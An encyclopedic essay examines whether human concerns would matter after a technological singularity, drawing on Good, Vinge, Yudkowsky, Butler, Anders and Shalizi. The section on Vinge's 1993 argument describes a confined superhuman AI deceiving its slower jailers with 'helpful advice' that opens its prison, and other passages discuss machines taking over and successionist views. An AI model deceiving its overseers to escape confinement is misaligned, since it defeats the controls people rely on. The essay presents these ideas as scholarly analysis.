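# Whether Human Concerns Would Still Matter After a Technological Singularity

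## What a singularity is, and four ways human concerns could become irrelevant

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that existing ways of understanding the world fail. Most writers expect that intelligence to be artificial, and call its most advanced form superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. Some people who expect a singularity conclude that nothing a human could say about the world after it would be worth saying, and that nothing a human wanted or did in that world would matter.

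Writers usually trace the idea to two texts, and neither draws that conclusion. The word "singularity", borrowed from mathematics and physics, supports only part of it.

### Where the idea comes from

In *John von Neumann*, a memorial of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue". The sentence does not mention thinking machines. Later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does, though Ulam only summarizes the conversation. The qualification "as we know them" is important because it leaves open the possibility that human affairs of some other kind could continue. Just before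 this, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on his fear that people might stop valuing abstract science, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Those different things would still be human interests.

The machines came from elsewhere. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists a 1951 passage by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The British statistician I. J. Good then worked out a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has four steps, of which the third appears here in the fuller form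 that the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it:

1. People build a machine that is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than any person.
3. People designed this machine. A better designer than people can therefore design a machine better than this one.
4. The new machine is a better designer than its predecessor, and so can design one that is better still, and so on.

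Good called the result an intelligence explosion: machines design better machines, which design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The steps establish what the machines could do. Chalmers adds that they might not do it, because a disaster might intervene, people might prevent it, or the designers, human or artificial, might not want to continue. Machines could also keep improving without ever becoming far better. If the first redesign improved a machine by ten percent, the next by five, the next by two and a half, and so on, the machines would improve for ever but never become even a quarter better than the original. An explosion therefore needs a further premise about the size of the improvements. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) uses the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction to state a strong version of this premise, that each improvement sets off, on average,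 more than one further improvement of similar size.

Whether that holds may depend on what the machines are improving. Forethought, a research group, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. It expects AI to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

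The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between a person and a machine. Chalmers accepts this as a simplification and measures intelligence by behaviour alone. On his scale, a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine could meet this standard without having any feelings or inner life, so even if Good's argument succeeded completely, it would not settle whose life matters, or how much.

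Good did not think that human wishes would become irrelevant. In his best-known sentence, he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes the sentence without this condition, as does Sandberg (2009) in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The omission changes the meaning, because Good was saying that people would have nothing left to invent if they had first managed to stay in charge. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had been blunter. He expected that people would no longer need to work, that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later objected that no such machine would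 be anybody's tool. Good did plead ignorance about how ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was admitting ignorance about engineering, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can know anything about the world those machines would make.

### What the word implies

Vinge gave "singularity" its present use in a 1983 magazine column, and the word brings two images with it.

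In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no proper value. The simplest example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero. A growth curve can also have a singularity at a particular date. Sandberg reviews models in which knowledge, X, grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps people to find more. If φ is 1, X grows exponentially but is finite at every date, whereas if φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a particular date. For example, if φ is 2 and X starts at X₀, then X at time t is X₀/(1 − gX₀t), and the denominator reaches zero when t equals 1/(gX₀).

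Chalmers describes a version for machines, in which AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and they run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers notes that physics forbids this, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level before reaching a physical limit.

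This image misleadingly suggests a fixed date and an infinite quantity. One well-known prediction of this kind reached its date in November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) describes how the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted nearly two thousand years of population estimates to such a curve in 1960. Their formula is roughly 179 billion people divided by the number of years remaining. It gives a little under 3 billion for 1960, which was about right, 179 billion with one year to go, and no answer on the last day. The exact date was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the outcome and expected social or biological limits to prevent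 it.

The projections were fairly accurate for about three decades. They began to fail around 1993 because people chose to have fewer children, the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. When the predicted day came, the formula was undefined, but the actual population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

A singularity of this sort is a property of a formula. It means that the formula will stop working, perhaps because some real change is coming, but it leaves open whether another formula would do better. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including infinite progress, which few people, if any, find plausible. He complains that critics still dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because of the word. Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", which has a narrower meaning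 in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function can swing back and forth without approaching infinity, as sin(1/x) does near zero, where it moves between −1 and 1 ever faster and never settles. Ulam may have meant "essential" loosely, but the technical meaning fits his sentence better than infinity does.

The other image comes from astronomy. Vinge's column, as Transpolitica quotes it, compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". An event horizon surrounds that centre, and nothing inside it can get out, including light and information. The comparison implies that no cleverness or effort before the transition would reveal anything about what comes after it.

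That goes too far even for black holes. Physicists calculate what should happen inside them, although nobody outside can check the answer. A horizon also stops light and matter only from getting out, so a traveller who has crossed it can still receive messages from home. Taken strictly, the analogy supports the idea that people cannot see what lies beyond a singularity, but counts against the idea that nothing they send ahead will arrive. News never comes back from the future, with or without a singularity, so if the world after one is harder to foresee than next week, the reason must lie in the minds that would run it.

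Current usage has drifted from this. In June 2025 Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that things were "much less weird" than one might expect. Someone who can report this is not behind the kind of barrier that Vinge described. In July 2026 Altman said that we are now "in the singularity", and Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. Such disagreements depend largely on what each side means by the term. Yudkowsky sorts the meanings into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He argues that their modest versions support one another but their strong versions conflict. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast in 2005 that AI would reach the human level around 2029 and that people and computers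 would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who accepts that timetable cannot also maintain that the world after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable.

In an 1873 essay quoted by Transpolitica, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used an older sense of the word, writing of singular points at which an influence too small to measure decides a very large outcome. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Prediction fails at such points because small acts there have such large effects. If a technological singularity were like that, what people said and did shortly before it would matter more than usual rather than become irrelevant.

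### Four claims in one word

So a future can be impossible to foresee and still depend on what people do. "Irrelevant" can mean that people can't foresee the future, that the future doesn't depend on what they do, or either of two other things. Ordinary life has cases in which each of the four is true without the others.

The prediction claim is that nothing humans say now about the world after a singularity is worth saying, because that world cannot be foreseen. The mother of a newborn is in the same position, since she cannot foresee what work her daughter will do at forty or what she will believe. Yet the mother's advice may still be worth having by then, her wishes will have shaped much of her daughter's life, and nobody thinks the mother's own life matters less because she could not see ahead.

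According to the contribution claim, nothing a human says or makes after a singularity would be worth having, because machines would do it better. Humans would then be like a diner in a very good restaurant who cannot cook. He could do nothing in the kitchen to improve the meal, but he has read the menu and knows roughly what is coming, the kitchen is making what he ordered, and the purpose of its work is his enjoyment.

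The influence claim is that human wishes would no longer affect what happens. For example, a retired football coach watching a match on television has no influence on it, even though he may foresee the next substitution, his commentary may be better than the broadcaster's, and his life is worth as much as ever.

The last claim, the value claim, is that human lives and concerns would matter less after a singularity, or not at all. A sheepdog's day is easy to predict, it gathers sheep better than any shepherd could, and somebody lets it out when it scratches at the door. But in a fire, almost everyone would rescue a child before the dog. Whether they would be right to, and whether the dog's lesser intelligence is the reason, are moral questions that measuring the dog's abilities can't answer.

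The claims can still affect one another. For example, people whose work nobody needs may lose influence, but that prediction about economics and politics needs its own evidence. If a machine proves a theorem that no living mathematician could prove, that is good evidence for the contribution claim, at least within mathematics. It is not evidence that people couldn't switch the machine off or that a mathematician's life has become less important.

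Vinge and those who follow him rely mainly on the prediction claim. Their critics argue that people can know some things about any superintelligence in advance. On the influence claim, some people expect humans to lose control, suddenly or gradually, while others think machines can remain in human service. A third group replies that humans lost control to markets and bureaucracies long ago. The dispute over the contribution claim is whether work keeps its worth once something else does it better. On the value claim, a few writers would accept or welcome AI in humanity's place, but most would not.

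## The view that nothing human carries over

Vinge first encountered the prediction claim as a problem in writing fiction. Early in his career, he proposed a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. John W. Campbell, then a leading science fiction editor, rejected it with a note saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story.

In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge extended the difficulty from one story to the real future. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought the prospect "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He wrote that an author who wanted to set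 a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to understand the story's world.

He gave his reason more exactly in a 2001 interview quoted in the same dictionary. Once a machine matched human intelligence, "the creative impetus would not be from us", so the future would be "in some sense unknowable". A novelist can guess what people would do with a faster ship because people mostly want familiar things, but nobody has the same grounds for guessing what a nonhuman intelligence would want.

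The novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) turns this view into a detective story. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens 2015), a thesis on the idea in fiction, summarizes the plot. A few people come out of suspended animation some fifty million years from now and find the Earth empty. Somebody murders one of their leaders, and each suspect has a theory about where everyone else went: ecological collapse, nuclear war, aliens. One character has a better explanation. By 2200 people had learned to increase human intelligence, and within another fifty years or so they could achieve any goal they could state without contradicting themselves. After that "there would still be goals and there would still be striving", but the survivors could not understand them. The character thinks it absurd to call this an extinction.

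### The 1993 argument

Vinge (1993) argued for this view in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might "wake up", large networks might wake up together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

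Vinge then compared how animals and people solve problems. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which works by trial in the world itself. If the climate turns colder, many animals may die over many generations before a species evolves thicker fur. A person can imagine the winter beforehand and make a coat. Vinge reckoned that running such "what if's" in their heads lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Superhuman minds would run them much faster still, and would use some of that speed to design their successors. He therefore expected a change as great as the one that separates humans from the lower animals. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version he revised for the *Whole Earth Review*, calls it a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

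This comparison is better evidence about speed than about understanding. An audience watching a film at a thousand times its normal speed sees a blur, but they could follow all of it if the projectionist slowed it down. Vinge saw this gap in the argument and filled it with a distinction he drew while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have about 114 years to think for every hour that passed outside, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge called this kind of mind, human-like but faster, weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a mind different and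 greater in kind. He admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like, and used a dog to illustrate the difference: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A dog's mind running a million times faster than normal would get through a thousand years in under nine hours. The dog would presumably learn more about smells, but it still wouldn't understand human concepts such as a mortgage, because extra time doesn't change how its mind works. Vinge allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better.

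Campbell's objection applies mainly to strong superhumanity. A novelist can write a detective who thinks faster than the novelist does, by spending a month on an inference that the detective makes in a second, but this doesn't work for thoughts that the novelist could never have.

The distinction also separates the influence claim from the prediction claim. The prisoner threatens the jailers' control, which bears on influence, but anyone can predict that the prisoner wants to get out. Only strong superhumanity supports the prediction claim. The dog illustrates that claim but does not prove it, since it remains to be shown that such minds would be to people as people are to dogs. Unlike a dog, to which nobody can explain a mortgage, people can at least be told things.

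Vinge did not think that rules would work any better than confinement. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and somebody else would build the unrestricted model. He thought laws against such machines would also fail, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that others get it first.

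Vinge qualified this argument by adding that "we are the initiators." A small push can start an avalanche, and people could still choose the conditions in which the transition began, although they might not know which choice was right. Maxwell made a similar point about the balanced rock. In notes he added in 2003, printed in a later edition of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he said the chance of choosing those conditions depended on the speed of the transition. A "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, would leave almost no room for planning. A "soft takeoff" would last decades, perhaps more than a century, and would leave a good deal of room. So he rejected the influence claim for the time before the transition, though he accepted it for the time after.

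The same notes contain what he considered the strongest argument that no singularity would come, which is that engineers might build enough hardware but never manage to organize it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. If a tenfold improvement in hardware moved software one step forward, a thousandfold improvement would move it only three.

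### Why even the kindest outcome would be alien

Vinge imagined bad outcomes in which people die out, or in which human-level minds survive as components of larger ones, some with a single-mindedness that, he wrote, "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". But his most original argument assumes that everything goes well, so that people become their own successors and nobody has to die. Those who prefer not to change are treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of "godlike slaves".

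Vinge thought that a mind that lived for ever without growing would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To avoid that, it would have to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, for "the soul that it was originally".

In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview for *Wired*, Vinge said that a creature a million or a billion times greater than you would resemble you about as much as you resemble the fertilized egg you came from, and that this was "beginning to sound like death again". Kelly said it sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but added that it was still the end of Kevin Kelly. He compared the self to a thimble of indigo dye, so dark that it looks black. The dye would still turn a bathtub of water quite blue, but the self has to keep growing, and the colour gets fainter in each larger vessel,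 although no dye is lost.

The two men did not disagree about what would happen. A woman of fifty has little in common with herself at two, and hardly anyone calls that a death. Vinge granted that the later being would be "everything the original was", and vastly more. Whether such growth counts as surviving depends on what a person wants from survival. The dye comparison therefore better supports the claim that people can't picture their distant successors than the claim that human lives would have stopped mattering.

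His other difficulty concerns the boundaries between minds. It is usually clear where one person stops and the next begins, because people share thoughts through speech and writing, which are slow. Vinge expected that strongly superhuman minds could communicate far faster, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. Promises, property, punishment and votes all depend on being able to count the people involved. If two colleagues pool their memories for a day and then separate, each might remember making a promise that only one of them made, and it is unclear who has to keep it. If a mind makes forty copies of itself for an afternoon's work and then lets thirty-nine of them lapse, that might be a massacre, or it might be more like forgetting something trivial.

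Vinge wrote that the world after a singularity would be too strange for "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only narrow channels between them. He thought some notions of ethics would still apply, and he suggested two. One was a rule he remembered from I. J. Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", though most of his friends didn't believe in it because it is hard to say what the superiors would get out of it. The other was that minds might distinguish themselves from others by how much information flowed between them. He also placed the new era in a tradition of change and cooperation older than humanity, and wrote that much of what people value, "knowledge, memory, thought", need never be lost.

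Vinge's view is therefore narrower than the one people often credit to him, and he is partly to blame. In the *Wired* interview, according to Elon University's database of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet two years earlier he had told his NASA audience to expect fast links and merging selves, and said that thinking about strong superhumanity would yield the best guesses about the world to come. He could not have expected any best guesses if he literally believed that the future was completely unknowable. His later phrase, "in some sense unknowable", is consistent with his having made these predictions.

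### Yudkowsky's more extreme version, and his retreat

The young Yudkowsky stated this view without qualifications. In *Sites*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote at seventeen. He said it would "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and explain why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity. He also offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky argued that problems are hard only for a given level of intelligence, so a mind far enough above the human level would find all of ours obvious.

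He called such minds Powers, a name from Vinge's fiction, and wrote that they "are beyond our ability to comprehend". Eleven days after the announcement, a list member writing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted the sentence in *PHIL* and answered that belief in such beings looked like religious faith. The critic's argument survives in the reply Yudkowsky posted the next day. Twirlip argued that greater minds might have more memory and speed, but that this is only the difference between an old computer and a new one. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and nobody had given any reason to think there was another such step above humans. An open-minded person could therefore understand anything a Power did, "given time and data".

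By this argument, the dog in Vinge's example is like a wristwatch and people are already like computers. This is a good objection to strong superhumanity in principle, but in practice it depends heavily on the qualifier "given time", because a person could not understand a plan that would take ten thousand years to read.

Yudkowsky himself was soon dissatisfied with the essay, though at first for a different reason. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had got "large chunks of it wrong". He had assumed that the Powers would raise him to their own level because they would be ethical. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but now thought that they might take people apart for spare atoms because it was efficient. He asked whether it would be so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". A year later, *Frequently Asked Questions About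 the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors". This comes close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. His certainty about the Powers' ethics is also hard to reconcile with the essay, since anyone who finds the Powers utterly incomprehensible has no grounds for being sure that they are ethical.

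Yudkowsky had earlier called it futile to discuss life after the singularity, but in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) he offered "a series of educated guesses" about it. He listed ways in which humans and superintelligences might share a world and gave each a rough probability. He thought it moderately probable that the superintelligences would find a way out of this universe and leave people to themselves. He thought it less likely that they would keep an archive of every stage of a growing mind, so that the original person "would always be around as a backup". Such an archive would be one answer to Vinge's image of the thimble of dye, since it would preserve the original person.

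The larger change came when he rejected the underlying argument. As a young man he had reasoned that there was nothing to lose by hurrying to build a superintelligence. If moral value was real, the machine would probably discover it, and if it wasn't, a world in which the machine killed everyone would be no worse than this one. But a machine that discovers what is right may have no inclination to do it, so hurrying could put everything of value at risk.

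Yudkowsky had once trusted greater minds to find the right values unaided. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued for nearly the reverse. He wrote that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth, and he thought those values would survive only if people took great care to pass them on. His best example is boredom. A superintelligence with almost every human value except the wish for variety might work out the single best experience and repeat it identically for as long as the universe lasted.

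Yudkowsky also returned to the question of what anyone would do with endless life. His early *Singularity Fun Theory* asked whether immortals would have to alter themselves until they enjoyed spending a thousand years carving table legs, a repetitive existence like Vinge's tape loop. He replaced it with a longer series of posts in 2008 and 2009, arguing that minds could keep finding new and harder things to enjoy if they grew at a sensible pace. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

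### Whether the idea silenced fiction

Most novelists cared less about the fate of the cosmos than about whether they could still write about it. Vinge reported in 1993 that the writers who try hardest to predict what technology will do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

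In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, Doctorow explained the difficulty as one of storytelling. A story builds and releases tension, so the reader has to recognize when somebody is in danger, happy, or sad. If being human changes enough, all of these become "unrecognizable to us". Doctorow had run into a mild form of the problem in his novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, whose characters restore themselves from backups after an assassination or even a cold. Because murder is only a nuisance to them, the suspense has to come from something else.

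Vinge said that writers had "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots, and he used several himself. The device in his *Omni* column was a nuclear war, and *Marooned in Realtime* follows the people who missed the singularity. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, superhuman thought is possible only near the edge of the galaxy. Salon (1999) noted that he set its successor, *A Deepness in the Sky*, in a time when computers were still not sentient. These are good devices, and by using them Vinge concedes the point, since they all make room for people by shutting out the greater minds.

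The novelist Jo Walton was tired of this by July 2008. In Reactor's *The Singularity Problem and Non-Problem* (2008), she recalled reading *Marooned in Realtime* as a terrific piece of invention and being astonished to learn from an afterword that Vinge believed it. She thought the idea was good for perhaps two or three stories, but writers now felt obliged to set their books after a singularity or explain why there hadn't been one. Many seemed afraid of the kind of book she liked best, with aliens, spaceships and technology better than ours but still imaginable. In Vinge's novel, she herself went back to the journal of a woman living alone on the far-future Earth.

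Walton had little evidence that the idea was stopping people from writing that kind of book. She had asked readers of her blog for recommendations and got only one that was new to her. In Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010), Doctorow replied to a different critic that the novels were full of "problems lurking inside the solutions", which is a very human subject. Stephens concluded in 2015 that the idea had given science fiction new concerns and was no "genre-killer". The idea probably discouraged one type of story and encouraged another. This is consistent with a comparison Walton made on a convention panel covered in io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?* She said that Vinge had written excellent fiction within the constraint, as people write excellent sonnets, but that people also want to write other kinds of poem.

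She also argued that the singularity would not happen, because technologies improve quickly and then plateau. Someone in 1950 who saw that top speeds had gone from twenty miles an hour to supersonic in a century might have expected travel faster than light by 1983. In 2008 jets were still only slightly faster than those of 1950. Even computers, she wrote, were "only incrementally better than they were in 1987".

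Walton is still right about jets, but she was wrong about computers at the time, at least about their components. Under Moore's law, which Stephens says proved accurate, the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, so it would have doubled about ten times between 1987 and 2008, a thousandfold increase. Walton was judging by what people did with their computers, where the change was harder to see then than it is now. People have since used that growing power to build programs that hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, and as of December 2026 progress in AI has been speeding up, with no sign of a plateau. Progress may still level off, which would show that Vinge's event isn't going to happen, but he could still be right about what would follow if it did.

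Her complaint about fiction has held up better than her forecast. In a remark that Willison (2023) posted, the computer scientist Donald Knuth said that novelists had written for decades about what might follow a singularity, but as far as he knew, none had realized that a world of slightly intelligent machines would almost surely come first, with millions of people using them at practically no cost. People were still in charge of that world before the singularity.

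### The argument as premises

Laid out in steps, the case for the view is Vinge's, apart from the conclusion, which he did not draw.

1. If people can create minds greater than their own, they will, because each step brings an advantage that rivals would otherwise take. This supports none of the four claims by itself, but the others need it.
2. Such minds would try out ideas far faster than people can, and would design still better minds, so most new ideas would come from them. This supports the contribution claim, although being slower at producing ideas is not the same as having none worth hearing.
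3. Some of these minds would differ from human ones in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and no amount of time would let a person follow their thinking. This supports the prediction claim, and the claim is only as strong as the comparison with the dog.
4. Nobody could confine these minds, or bind them with rules, without making them less capable than somebody else's. This supports the influence claim for the time after the transition. It leaves people free to shape the conditions beforehand.
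5. People who joined the greater minds would have to keep growing until they had little in common with their former selves. This supports the prediction claim. It supports the value claim only for someone who thinks that a life loses its worth by turning into a different one.
6. Minds that copy and merge would not fit moral ideas made for separate persons. This is the nearest that Vinge comes to the value claim, and it falls short, because a morality that needs revising for new kinds of mind may still apply to the old kind.
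7. Therefore nothing human carries over. This would need all four claims, along with a reason to think that knowledge, memory and thought, which Vinge expected to last, are not human enough to count.

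## The view that humanity is already being overtaken by its own machines

Vinge placed the singularity in the future because it required superhuman minds that nobody had yet built. Other writers think that humanity's own creations are overtaking it now, or did so long ago, and most of their arguments don't depend on a superhuman mind. Some of these writers mean physical machines, from steam engines to hydrogen bombs. Others mean markets and bureaucracies, and in the past few years a number of people have meant AI.

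### Machines as a rival line of evolution

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life and were developing much faster than plants or animals. He made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler traced steamships back to the lever. In his account, usefulness to people took the place of natural selection, since people copy the machines that serve them well and stop making the others. Watches, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

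Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected them to surpass people in character as well as power, because they would have no greed, jealousy or guilty conscience. People would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man", which he thought might be quite comfortable. Farmers look after their animals, and the machines would have at least as much reason to look after people, who fuel them, mend them and build their offspring. He admitted that machines would depend completely on people until they had reproductive organs, which still seemed remote. A century later, Good described a similar form of reproduction in his intelligence explosion, where machines design other machines.

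The best argument in Butler's 1863 letter is about his own time. He wrote that more people every day were spending their lives tending machines. He called for "war to the death", in which people would destroy every machine of every sort. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, that would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country that had fought such a war and won.

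The letter is partly a joke, but many people still reason this way about technology they can't give up. Being unable to do without something shows dependence, not servitude. People also depend on wheat, and they plough, sow and harvest for it every year, but wheat makes no decisions. A more informative question is whether people can give up a particular machine once they think it does more harm than good. Sometimes they can. People gave up hydrogen airships and leaded petrol for cars, but they kept flying and driving.

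As long as people choose which machines to build by how useful they are, the process resembles dog breeding more than a contest between species. It would become a contest if something else determined which machines get built, such as military competition that forces armies to build a weapon none of them wants. Good came to fear this. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes a 1998 note in which Good revisited his claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. He now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing machines from taking over.

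John Gray, a British political philosopher, shares this view of competition but expects no single winner. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (2026), he suggests that AI systems serving hostile states might start a nuclear war. The war could destroy the machines, because data centres need electricity and fresh water, and leave scattered human survivors. If so, Butler's machines would still depend on conditions that people maintain for them.

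### Shame before the things people make

While Butler asked what machines would do to people, the philosopher Günther Anders, who fled Nazi Germany and for a time did odd jobs in American factories, asked how people feel when they compare themselves with machines. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), he described "Promethean shame", named after the Titan who gave fire to humanity. Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* quotes his definition of one stage of it as "shame at not being a thing". A lathe is made to a specification for a purpose and has spare parts, whereas a person is born by accident, wears out and exists in only one copy. According to Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, people can feel this shame even when nobody is watching, which is unusual for shame, and it includes a wish to be as repairable and replaceable as a machine.

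Anders supported this with deliberately exaggerated observations of daily life, which can't show how common the feeling is. The feeling also depends on what people compare. Hardly anyone is ashamed of being slower than a car, because hardly anyone ranks people by their top speed, but a packer who can't keep up with the conveyor belt may well be ashamed, because her employer ranks workers by how many boxes they fill. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies this to AI, which encourages people to judge more and more of life by speed, scale and efficiency, measures on which they are bound to lose. They might then believe that human lives matter less, which is the value claim, without anyone having given them a reason to think it true.

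Anders's other main idea is the Promethean gap. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026), an essay on the recent English translation of the book, explains it as the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. Anders's chief example was the hydrogen bomb. A pilot can kill hundreds of thousands of people with one in a morning, but he can't grieve hundreds of thousands of times as much as he would for a neighbour.

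This obstacle to foresight differs from the one Vinge described, which was that people could not follow a greater mind. The engineers who build a bomb may understand every part of it and still fail to imagine a burning city. If Anders is right, people can become unable to foresee the future without creating anything more intelligent than themselves.

Dawsey criticizes Anders from the socialist left for blaming machines for what capitalism does with them. Anders thought it absurd to treat the atom bomb as one problem for the middle class and another for the working class. Dawsey asks who would resist the rule of machines if everyone suffers from the same failure of imagination. The bomb is a good example for Anders, since it would kill owners and workers alike, but the conveyor belt fits Dawsey's argument better because somebody sets its speed and somebody profits when it runs faster.

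One of Anders's own stories also suggests that the machine may not be the main problem. He wrote that during the Korean War a computer worked out what the American forces should do. In Fuchs's retelling, General Douglas MacArthur consulted the computer himself, whereas in the essay on the soul the decisions were taken from him and given to it. In both versions, the operators could enter only what they could put into numbers, so the destruction of lives and countries was treated as a matter of profit and loss. Clerks with pencils could have done the same, and offices had long been doing so.

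### A singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks that such offices, together with markets, have already brought about everything people expect of a singularity. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) lists six expected features and says that each has already appeared. He identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution and the long nineteenth century, and adds: "It was over by the close of 1918." In physics, an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it, so the title places the singularity among the causes of the present. This reverses Vinge's image of the singularity as a horizon from which no information can reach us.

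1. Technology grows exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses can't extrapolate far ahead. The nineteenth century fits this well.
2. Human life changes enormously and bewilderingly, including people's surroundings, their habits of mind and how they organize themselves. This is his firmest point, because within a few generations millions of people exchanged villages for industrial cities.
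3. The old limits of space and time disappear. After 1866, a telegram could cross the Atlantic in minutes, when a letter took more than a week by ship.
4. People embrace the fusion of humanity and machines. This is the weakest of the six. The Italian Futurists were certainly enthusiastic about machines before the First World War, but nobody in 1918 had actually merged with one.
5. Vast, inhuman systems arise that process information, communicate and control. Shalizi means "the self-regulating market system" and modern bureaucracies, both public and private. They treat people "like straw dogs", which in ancient China were ritual objects that people discarded after the ceremony.
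6. These systems keep expanding and draw in more and more of the world. Shalizi calls this a "drive" for want of a better word, because he thinks the systems have no purposes and "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

His last remark limits the comparison, because Vinge's singularity comes from intelligence greater than human, and Shalizi's from systems that he thinks have none. Shalizi's list shows that most of the effects expected of a singularity can occur without superhuman intelligence. It gives less support to Vinge's version of the claim that the future becomes unpredictable. Nobody in 1800 could have foreseen the world of 1918, but a patient guide could have explained it to a visitor from 1800, as people now explain it to schoolchildren. Vinge thought that some of what superhuman minds did would be beyond any explanation.

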